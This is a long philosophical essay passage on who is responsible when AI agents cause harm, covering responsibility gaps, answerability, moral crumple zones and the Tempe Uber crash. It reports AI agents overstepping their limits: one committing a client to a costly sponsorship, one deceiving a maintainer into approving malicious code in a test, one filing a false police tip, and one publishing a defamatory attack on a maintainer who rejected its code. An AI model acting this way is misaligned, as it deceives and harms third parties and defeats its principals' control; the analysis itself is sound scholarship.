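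One reasonable test is whether the person could have learned from the description what to do differently. "An agent that can send messages may agree to terms I would refuse" passes, because it suggests asking the agent to check before it agrees to anything. "It may do something odd" fails, because the only precaution it suggests is not to use the agent. By this test Heyneman could have foreseen enough, even though he couldn't have foreseen a Swiss businessman with a price of 24,000 francs. Similarly, the lift manufacturer can predict that the system will leave some passenger standing in the lobby, though not which one, and can set a maximum wait.

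Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs asks for the impossible, since nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does. Champagne compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that may choose their own direction. It would seem unfair to hold a police officer who fired it responsible for where the bullets went.

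But anyone who knew about the cowboys and still fired the gun in a crowded street would have to justify that decision. People can also limit an agent without predicting what it will do. A program that can't send messages can't accept an offer by email, however freely it chooses among its other options. And Champagne's objection applies only to machines with something like free will, which Champagne thinks nobody has built yet, so it gives little support to the claim that there was a responsibility gap in Davos.

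The reply from foresight works well for familiar kinds of harm. It does not settle cases in which people took proper precautions against the known risks and the system did damage in some other way.

### Control over the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the people involved had it. On his demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur in any of them without that order. A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time therefore controls whether the bombing happens, even though the drone carries it out.

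An order to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets is more like an instruction to an AI agent. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs this particular target, since in similar situations it would have picked another one or none. But the commander does control whether there is a drone over the region that may bomb something, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

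Himmelreich presents the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true: the commander has no control over the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Some philosophers reject the second claim. They may accept moral luck, the view that people can be responsible for outcomes they don't control, or they may trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver. Himmelreich rejects the third claim and holds that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for taking the risk.

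Himmelreich uses two examples to show that this does not excuse the commander. In one, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but that is no excuse. The other example is a mountain rescue, chosen because the commander, unlike the killer, meant well. An injured climber will die without help, and everyone knows that a rescue is dangerous. The rescue commander sends the rangers anyway, and the climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander hoped they would survive, but must still answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one.

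The rescue is the better comparison with Heyneman, because the killer knows that someone will die either way. It also shows how limited the conclusion is. Heyneman controlled whether an agent that could make promises in his name was running that night, and he can be asked to justify that. His control doesn't settle whether he is also to blame, which depends on how carefully he set the agent up. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could therefore accept all of Himmelreich's argument and still say that nobody deserves blame for the sponsorship itself.

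### A gap or an accident?

Suppose everyone took due care, the system caused harm anyway, and nobody is to blame. People who believe in responsibility gaps think that something has gone wrong with our moral practices, while their opponents think the harm was an accident.

Some see a responsibility gap because a person who did the same thing would be blameworthy. Sparrow makes this comparison with the human pilot, and Himmelreich makes it part of the definition of a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call it "the anthropomorphic mistake". If AI systems are minimal agents, we should compare them to young children instead. When a toddler with attentive parents breaks a vase, no one is to blame, and this isn't a responsibility gap.

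Their earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), already denied that there are any responsibility gaps. Either the harm is blameless, or someone is to blame indirectly, such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators. The 2024 paper also sets out step by step an argument that they had earlier made more informally, that the idea of a gap is incoherent. It defines a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. Then:

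1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do what can't be done.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.
4. It therefore can't be true both that blame is fitting and that nobody can receive it.

The argument works against anyone who accepts that definition. But Sparrow doesn't need to say that blame is fitting when the aircraft bombs the soldiers. His first premise sets a condition for using a weapon at all, so he can say that an army wrongs its enemies by choosing a weapon for which nobody will be responsible.

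Königs disputes that premise. The usual rules of conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate, and use the least harmful means. An army can obey or break these rules whether or not anyone is responsible for what its machines do. Sparrow had already argued that respect requires more than following these rules, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. Königs thinks an army could show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that sparing a single life matters more than sending the right message.

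Königs also addresses the worry that gaps would encourage recklessness. Since a gap never excuses carelessness or malice, careless people can still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. This seems right, though it assumes that others can find out who was careless. The argument about respect is weaker. Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why, and they can't learn this from a monument. An officer who has to explain why the risk was worth taking at least gives them part of an answer.

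Champagne argues that Königs can't consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist and deny that they are a problem, because a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition. Königs had anticipated this objection and says that if gaps are problems by definition, then there are none. This part of the dispute is therefore about what "responsibility gap" means.

Champagne's more substantial point is that people make robots, unlike hurricanes, and could choose not to, so someone should have to answer for the harm robots do. But that is a reason to question whoever released the robot, and Champagne does suggest holding those people answerable. If they owe an answer, it is misleading to say that no one is responsible.

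Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is what they call a control gap. An agent has one if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not, if the risk she posed was acceptable. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, and the people who design, build and regulate the machine have a duty to keep its risk within that level. They can do so by improving the machine, giving people meaningful control over it, or changing the conditions in which it operates.

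The Davos agent probably had a control gap, since it could accept an expensive offer without any reliable way of telling whether Heyneman could afford it. The gap existed before the agent contacted anybody. The concept's main advantage is that developers can look for such gaps and close them before anyone gets hurt. It was less useful to the organisers, who already had an unpaid bill and wanted to know whom to talk to.

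### Taking responsibility

Someone could volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous robot does. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) takes this to mean that a commander can and must accept liability to blame and punishment in advance, and rejects that view. Kiener instead proposes that people can make themselves answerable for harm the system causes, before or after it happens, through a speech act, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it.

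Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps. He doesn't dispute what anyone controlled or foresaw, but he denies that responsibility can come only from control and foresight. His proposal is much more plausible because it is limited to answerability. A mother can promise to explain and pay for what her adult son did, but she can't make herself deserve his punishment by offering to take it.

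The proposal also depends on someone being willing. If Heyneman had told the organisers that the agent's mistake was no concern of his, Kiener's speech act would not have taken place, and they would have needed some other reason to hold him to account. It also matters who volunteers. A company can explain why its agent behaved as it did and change the product, while a user can often do little more than apologise. (Kiener has since argued that AI produces an abundance of responsibility and not a gap, a claim that belongs with the view that many people are responsible.)

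Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, explain that the two sides often misunderstand each other because there are two kinds of theory of responsibility. On one kind, people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as control over what they do, and it is appropriate to hold them responsible only if they have those capacities. On the other kind, which builds on Strawson's idea about resentment and gratitude, the practice of holding one another responsible determines who is responsible.

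Sparrow and Himmelreich both belong to the first camp, although they disagree about whether there is a gap. The philosopher Daniel Tigard belongs to the second, and thinks our practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Oimann and Tollon found nobody in the second camp who believes in gaps. That makes sense, because someone who thinks responsibility depends on our practices can treat an apparent gap as a reason to adapt them.

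The organisers held Heyneman responsible, and on a practice-based theory this carries some weight. But it can't be decisive, because toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. Defenders of such theories therefore say that the reaction has to be fitting, and they then have to explain when it is. That explanation will probably involve control and knowledge, so even on a practice-based theory we still have to ask what Heyneman could have known and done.

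### Innocent instructions and criminal means

The hardest case for the critics is a system that commits what would be a crime and gets an innocent person to help. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a contribution accepted into a widely used program, and the agent tricks the maintainer into approving malicious code, as Mythos 5 tried to do in the British test. The maintainer approved the code but was deceived, and the user never wanted any deception.

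When a person tricks someone into carrying out a crime, the law can treat the trickster as the one who committed it and the helper as an innocent instrument. Here the trickster is a machine, and many serious crimes require intent or knowledge. If the machine can't have either in the legal sense, no one may be guilty of the fraud, even though every other element of fraud was present.

This is a real but narrow gap in criminal guilt. Someone may still have been careless, and someone may still have to answer for running the agent. The gap also narrows over time, because the excuse of not having foreseen a step weakens as that kind of step becomes familiar. The first developer whose agent deceives a stranger may be able to say that nobody expected it, but later developers can't say that once such incidents have been well publicised.

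### The false tip in Philadelphia

An instruction with no harmful aim can lead to a false statement to the police, as happened on 18 July 2026. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, gives Anthropic's account. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

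Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police complained that they had not heard about it for months.

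Anthropic answered for the incident. On 9 October it published a report on this and other unintended actions by its models and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The police said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from submitting false information.

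Anthropic both made and ran the model, so it could not pass the question to a separate user. As far as anyone has reported, no employee chose the police website or the content of the tip. That fits the premises about control and foresight if those premises concern this particular step. But Anthropic did decide to run a model that could act on live webpages, and Himmelreich would expect it to answer for that kind of decision.

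According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a chatbot's statements and promises create a special kind of responsibility gap, because a speech act always creates commitments to other people. Anyone who offers information about a murder, for example, can expect the police to ask how they know. Anthropic could explain how the tip came to be sent, but there was no witness behind it for a detective to question.

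## The view that many people are responsible and the nearest one gets the blame

Anthropic had both made and run the model that sent the false tip, so the police knew whom to ask. Most harmful steps have more contributors. The Davos sponsorship involved Heyneman, the designers at Tasklet, the developers of the underlying language model, and the businessman who made the offer. People who believe in responsibility gaps point out that each of them has an excuse. Those who think many people are responsible reply that an excuse may protect someone from blame, but that person still has something to answer for. They also warn that the person closest to the accident may end up answering for everyone.

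### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, an article from 2025, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability and not blameworthiness. On Kiener's account, it is enough for being answerable for a harm that a person meets two conditions:

1. They caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. They already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

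Neither condition mentions fault, and neither requires the person to have controlled or foreseen the outcome. Kiener therefore calls this answerability "strict".

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Like all drivers, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer from him, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. If he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting them.

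Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver has already hit the child, so the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

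Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. They could say that the parents want an explanation only because they don't yet know whether he was careful. Kiener replies that even if they already knew, the parents could still ask to hear the explanation from him. That seems right, though a sceptic might call what he owes them compassion and not responsibility. Kiener presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof.

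### From one driver to many contributors

With an AI system, many people can meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a car when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in a gap in the fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. Testers, regulators and the people who designed the warning lights may be answerable too.

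Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, since the presence of other contributors is no excuse. It may be sensible to question someone else before a person who contributed only a little, but that person still has to answer. Kiener excludes people whose work played no part. If a faulty backup system would have caused a crash but another fault caused it first, the designer of the backup is not answerable for the crash.

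In the Davos case, Heyneman was obliged not to let promises he couldn't keep go out in his name, and Tasklet's designers were obliged to guard against commitments users hadn't approved. It is less obvious that the developers of a general-purpose language model had a duty concerning conference sponsorships. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. The more broadly we understand that obligation, the more people are answerable, so some of the abundance of responsibility comes from this assumption.

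When many people are responsible, we can't in practice make them all answer, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener's earlier proposal that people can take responsibility through a speech act helps here. If Tasklet had volunteered to answer for the sponsorship, the organisers could have questioned Tasklet alone without treating it unfairly.

Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can object that the gap was about blame, and that Kiener has filled it with something else. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they help to cause, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. This leaves his critics to explain why blame is needed, but it won't satisfy people who think some harms call for blame whatever the answers reveal.

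### Who has to show that they took care

Kiener develops the view further in the book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), drawing on reverse burdens of proof in criminal law. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, explains how these work. Normally the prosecution must prove that the defendant did the prohibited thing and did it with a guilty state of mind. But under Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, a person found with a controlled drug must prove that they did not know or suspect what it was, and had no reason to. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sold unsafe food can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions.

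Such laws make defendants answer before anyone has shown they were at fault, but convict only those who can't give a good enough answer. Duff points out that we treat one another this way all the time. If I drive into your parked car, you expect an explanation from me immediately. I can avoid blame by saying the steering suddenly failed, but not if I had neglected to have the car checked.

This arrangement suits harm done by AI agents, because the injured party can rarely see what happened. The Davos organisers had only the messages. Heyneman knew what he had told the agent, and the company knew how it had tested the product and which settings it had chosen, so it makes sense to ask both Heyneman and the company to show what care they took.

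But a reversed burden of proof is hardest on the party with the least evidence. A company has records and lawyers, while a user who set a limit by voice and can't retrieve the agent's log can't show that the agent ignored the limit. Duff notes that a duty to produce some evidence is easier to reconcile with the presumption of innocence than a duty to prove innocence. Requiring ordinary users only to produce some evidence seems fair.

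### Many hands without a common project

Political theorists and lawyers knew of this difficulty long before AI. Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes it as the tendency for responsibility in complex organisations to spread across so many people that no individual seems accountable. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap is only this problem or a related one about collective agents.

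If we think of the AI system as a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we have to consider whether it belongs to a responsible collective. If we think it can't bear responsibility, we are left with a number of people who each contributed something. Llorca Albareda thinks AI does add new things to be responsible for, such as the data and criteria that developers use in training, and that the number of systems makes the problem bigger.

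This view explains much of the difficulty in cases like Davos, but not all of it. Suppose a hobbyist, working alone, trains a small model, builds an agent around it and runs it. The agent may still take a harmful step that she couldn't have predicted. No one else was involved, so whatever is puzzling about her responsibility has to do with control and foresight.

An AI agent also differs from an ordinary organisation. Soldiers or clerks who each contribute to a disaster usually belong to one enterprise, and someone in charge can answer for the whole. Heyneman wanted to go to Davos, Tasklet wanted a product that would suit thousands of customers, and the model's developers had probably never heard of either plan. None of them commanded the others. Nyholm's questions about who supervises a machine, who can stop it and who understands it therefore have several answers, and the people named may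 not be working together.

Kiener's account works fairly well here, because each person's obligation comes from their own role and not from a shared project. It is less helpful for deciding who pays. Several people can each be fully answerable for the sponsorship, but the organisers are entitled to the money only once. Someone then has to divide the cost, and the person who happens to be nearest may well get the largest share.

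### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then stuck open and more water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the readings it did have misled the operators. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps,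 and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had put up with trouble from the clogged pipe for weeks, and the plant had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. These were human errors too, as was the design of the control room, but "human error" generally meant the operators' mistakes.

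The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. They had to lower the nose to recover, which should have been simple, but neither pilot could tell from his own controls what the other was doing. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

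French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the way the aircraft gave feedback. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

According to Elish, this happens because automation takes over much of the control while the rules about responsibility stay the same. For decades, American regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. Over the same period, autopilots have taken over more of the flying, so pilots get less practice and are less attentive. Certification adds to the problem because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the pilot is the only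 part of the system that has officially malfunctioned. This can happen without anyone intending to shift the blame, which is why Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. Elish doesn't criticize automation as such, since it has made flying much safer.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while indicating to the technician that it hadn't delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests the technicians escaped blame because the facts came out slowly, after months of inquiry, and because they couldn't see the fault. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong but was badly placed to correct it. We can learn how blame shifts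 from these few striking cases, but we can't estimate how often it does.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, states that the car was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over in an emergency.

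According to the investigators' report, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software also disabled the safety features of the Volvo it was controlling, which, according to Elish, were expected to have stopped the car in time. Vasquez was looking down, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

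Eight days after the crash, a newspaper quoted the local police chief as saying that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts, while prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

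Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had given the task to one person when other companies used two. So she can be to blame for looking away and also have served as a crumple zone for Uber. If Zimmerman is right that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, neither party's failures reduce the other's responsibility.

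### When approval is real

In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars should change lanes by themselves only after the driver approved by clicking the turn signal. AI agents often have a similar button for approving a plan, a payment or a finished piece of work. Approval can settle who the author of a step is. If Heyneman had read "pay 24,000 francs for a sponsorship" and clicked yes, the payment would have become a means he intended. But if he had clicked without being able to judge the step, the record would show his approval even though his judgement had played no part in the decision.

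Buddeberg (2026) writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a human supervisor needs proposals they can understand, knowledge of how the system works, the ability to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and enough time to review it adequately. The accidents that Elish describes suggest that the supervisor also needs the power to act on what they find.

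A person asked to approve an agent's next step needs to know whatever would change their answer, including what the step will cost, whom it will bind and whether they can undo it. "Finalise participation with Swiss contact" may be an accurate summary of the step, but it omits the price. A complete log of every search and message could be just as useless if the price is on page 40. Buddeberg notes that if nobody can understand why a system reached a conclusion, a human intermediary can't justify that conclusion and can at best explain why people used the system.

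The approval also has to come at the right time. An agent can revise its plan as replies arrive, so someone who approves the plan in the evening hasn't approved a step the agent invents at 3 a.m. A review in the morning is too late if the agent has already sent a promise. The agent needs to stop for approval just before it makes a commitment to another person.

An employee who has to approve 200 actions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if they do nothing else. That is plenty of time to check a calendar entry, but not enough to check a contract.

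A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the system. A lawyer may understand every clause of a contract without knowing that the agent sometimes reports a term as agreed when the other side has only proposed it, and an engineer who knows this may miss a ruinous clause. The experience of the Air France pilots suggests that people who only review work may also gradually lose the skill that made them good reviewers.

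Finally, a person who can't refuse isn't really approving anything. According to Elish, the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. An office worker may have a "reject" button and still be unable to use it, because each rejection delays a deadline and brings a complaint from a manager. A refusal has to stop the step, and the person must be able to refuse without being punished.

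### When the output doubles

Software companies test these conditions on a large scale, because developers now review a lot of code they didn't write. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of proposed code changes per developer doubles while the share the firm later reverts does not rise.

This would be evidence against the simple prediction that more output means worse output. If the developers were approving bad code just to meet the target, we would expect the firm to undo a larger share of it. But if the share stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of mistakes also doubles, for example from 2 in 100 changes to 4 in 200.

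The share of reverted changes is also an indirect measure of review. A team may repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and some security flaws go unnoticed for years. Even if the code is as good as before, the reason could be that the AI writes good code, that automatic tests catch the mistakes, or that the reviewers work harder. The last possibility is important because, according to AIhub's discussion of Elish, human reviewers continually correct the errors of automated systems, and the systems then get the credit for being reliable. If that happened at the imagined firm, the steady figure would partly measure the reviewers' extra work.

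Such a result also might not apply to other kinds of approval. Developers can usually test a change before releasing it and undo it afterwards, but nobody can test a promise to a conference organiser in advance, and withdrawing it may cost money or damage goodwill.

### Scapegoats and careless delegators

The idea of a moral crumple zone can look like an excuse for people who chose to delegate. The operators at Three Mile Island worked with a control room others had designed, but Heyneman picked his agent, gave it a task that would benefit him, and went to bed. If he can call himself a crumple zone, it seems anyone can hand over a job and then complain of having too little control.

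But having little control when the harm occurs does not by itself put a person in a crumple zone. Elish's definition also requires that people have misattributed responsibility, so we have to establish that the blame is misplaced before we use the term. A person who could have restricted the agent in advance had control at that point, and can properly be blamed for using it badly.

But choosing to delegate doesn't always give a person that control. An employer may require them to use the agent, or the product may hide the setting that would make the agent ask. Advertising may also have given users good reason to believe it already asks.

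A practical test is to imagine a reasonably careful person with the same information, time, training and authority. If that person would probably have let the harmful step through too, blaming the actual person makes them a scapegoat, but if a careful person would have stopped it, we can fairly call the actual person careless. We also have to ask who created those conditions. Someone who can't check 200 actions a day has an excuse if the company assigned them that many, but not if they can't check them because they switched off the warnings to save time.

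Suppose a travel company's AI agent books a group of pensioners into a hotel that closed last year. In one version, a clerk with a target of one approval a minute approved the booking from a screen that showed only the hotel's name and price. A careful clerk would have done the same, so the manager who set the target and the designers of the screen are more responsible. In another version, the screen warned that the hotel hadn't confirmed, and the clerk had the time and authority to refuse but clicked "approve all" anyway. The clerk is then to blame, though the company may still have to explain why it offered an "approve all" button for unconfirmed hotels.

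## When a step the system chose falls outside the goal it was given

The agent that booked the pensioners into a closed hotel was doing its job, since they needed a hotel. A different complaint is that an agent took a step that was never part of its job. Whether a step was part of the job depends on the scope of the goal, which is the range of steps the goal authorises, given its permissions and limits. On most of the views, the goal-setter is responsible for steps inside the scope. The views differ on who is responsible for steps outside it, and on how to decide which steps are outside.

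Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her flat repainted before her parents arrive on Friday. The agent's steps can stand in four relations to that goal:

- A *necessary means* is a step that every route to the goal includes. Somebody has to let a painter into the flat.
- An *ordinary means* is one that people commonly use for such a goal, though other means would do. The agent might ask three firms for quotes and book one at the going rate.
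- A *means she would have vetoed* serves the goal, but she would have said no if the agent had asked. The agent might send her burglar alarm code to a painter it found an hour ago.
- A *new aim* replaces the goal or goes beyond it. The agent might notice that fresh paint raises the rent and start advertising the flat to tenants.

People often set goals without knowing what they require, so setting a goal doesn't authorise every step needed to reach it. Suppose a woman wants some painting done before her parents visit on Friday, and the only painter free before then charges four times the usual rate. She may prefer to let her parents see the old paint. Means-end coherence requires her to accept the means or give up the end, but it doesn't determine which, so an agent that pays the painter because there was no other way makes that choice for her.

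Ordinary means are safer, because people who assign a job expect the usual methods unless they say otherwise. But what is usual depends on whose goal it is. Companies often sponsor conferences to get onto the programme, so someone could argue that the Davos sponsorship was an ordinary means. That argument would be plausible for a firm with an events budget, but not for a tiny startup.

A weakness of the veto test is that nearly everyone says afterwards that they would have refused a step that went badly. If the agent books a reputable painter who spills paint on the carpet, the user will wish it had picked someone else, but she wouldn't have objected at the time. We therefore have to ask what she would have said then, without hindsight. Even so, the agent may have had no way of knowing the answer. She might have vetoed a firm because her ex-husband owns it, but if the agent couldn't have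 known that, she can hardly accuse it of ignoring her instructions.

To detect a new aim, we can ask whether the step would still make sense if the goal-setter had called off the job. If a friend had painted her flat on Wednesday, there would be no reason to send anyone the alarm code, but there would be as much reason as before to advertise for tenants. Those who consider her the author of the system's subgoals can still attribute sending the code to her, with some strain, because the system sent it only to achieve her goal. They can't attribute the advertisement to her, because the completion argument assumes that the system adopted the subgoal to achieve that goal. The view that the system is the author is strongest for steps like the advertisement, although she may still have to answer for using a system that takes them.

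### Limits set in advance and approval given later

A goal-setter can set some of the boundaries in advance. A standing limit, such as "never spend more than 200 francs without asking", applies to every goal she sets, so she doesn't have to foresee the particular step. The system can use the limit to rule out options, as she would use her other plans if she were doing the planning herself. The limit also records what she vetoed, so there is no need to argue about what she would have vetoed.

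Limits can conflict with goals. If a user sets a limit and later writes "get it done by Friday, whatever it costs", she may have lifted the limit or may only be impatient, and a careful system would ask whether the limit still applies.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses the word "mandate" for the authority that a person gives a system and can take back. It distinguishes the person who holds the mandate from the system's owner, who keeps the system running and can shut it down. The person who holds the mandate answers for the system's behaviour while the mandate is in force, and the owner answers for it when no mandate is in force. The mandate holder can be a customer and the owner a software company, so taking back the mandate needn't stop the program.

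Approval can also come afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If an assistant makes a deal without authority and the employer then adopts it, the law generally treats the deal as authorised from the start. The employer has to know the important facts when adopting it, and must accept the deal's obligations along with its benefits. If the agent agrees to pay a painter 350 francs despite the limit, and the woman sees the bill and lets the painter start, she has probably ratified the payment.

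Ratifying a decision makes her its author in the sense that others can hold her responsible for it, but not in the sense that her own reasoning settled it. Ratification also doesn't excuse a wrong to somebody else. If the agent had insulted her neighbour, her approval would only give the neighbour more reason to resent her. Heyneman never ratified the sponsorship, since he rejected it when he found out about it, and he decided separately to pay to attend.

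### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He described the incident in four blog posts, and AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the first. After the rejection, the agent looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and searched the internet for personal information about him. Its post accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts.

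Shambaugh closed the proposal for routine reasons. Matplotlib requires every new code submission to have a human who understands it. Shambaugh explained in the second post that he had also written up this problem as an exercise for beginners, which would be wasted on a machine.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running persistent AI agents on one's own computer. Its operator came forward anonymously after six days. Shambaugh published the operator's account in a post that is available in the AI Incident Database. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and propose the changes, and also to respond to issues and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on a proposal, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".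 The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right. Its "only real rule" was "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

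We can't be sure that the operator's account is true. Shambaugh put the probability that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 per cent. Part of the evidence is the timing. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, his own site, he showed that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. If the operator did direct it, the attack was an intended means and there is little to argue about. On the likelier version, each stage needs its own classification:

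1. *Proposing the code.* This was exactly what the operator had asked for. It still broke matplotlib's rules, because an operator can authorise an agent to submit code but can't waive another project's conditions.
2. *Replying to the rejection.* A reply was an ordinary means, and the operator had told the agent to reply without asking.
3. *Researching Shambaugh and writing the attack.* Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. If so, the attack served the goal, and was at most a means that the operator would have vetoed. But in a second post the agent drew lessons such as "Fight back", which suggests a campaign that would have made sense even if he had accepted the code. That would be a new aim.
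4. *Publishing it.* The operator had authorised blogging but had not seen this post. The "only real rule" arguably forbade it, though the instruction not to stand down pointed the other way.
5. *Leaving it up.* When the agent reported the criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional" and let it run on. The agent apologised, but the post stayed online.

The operator hardly adopted the attack by rebuking it, so it is difficult to call this ratification. But the operator now knew about the post and could presumably have removed it, so leaving it up was the operator's own omission, whoever wrote the attack.

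The agent later argued in a comment that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. This seems backwards, since a boss who set a limit in advance has the better excuse. (In the same discussion the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against putting much stock in what it wrote.)

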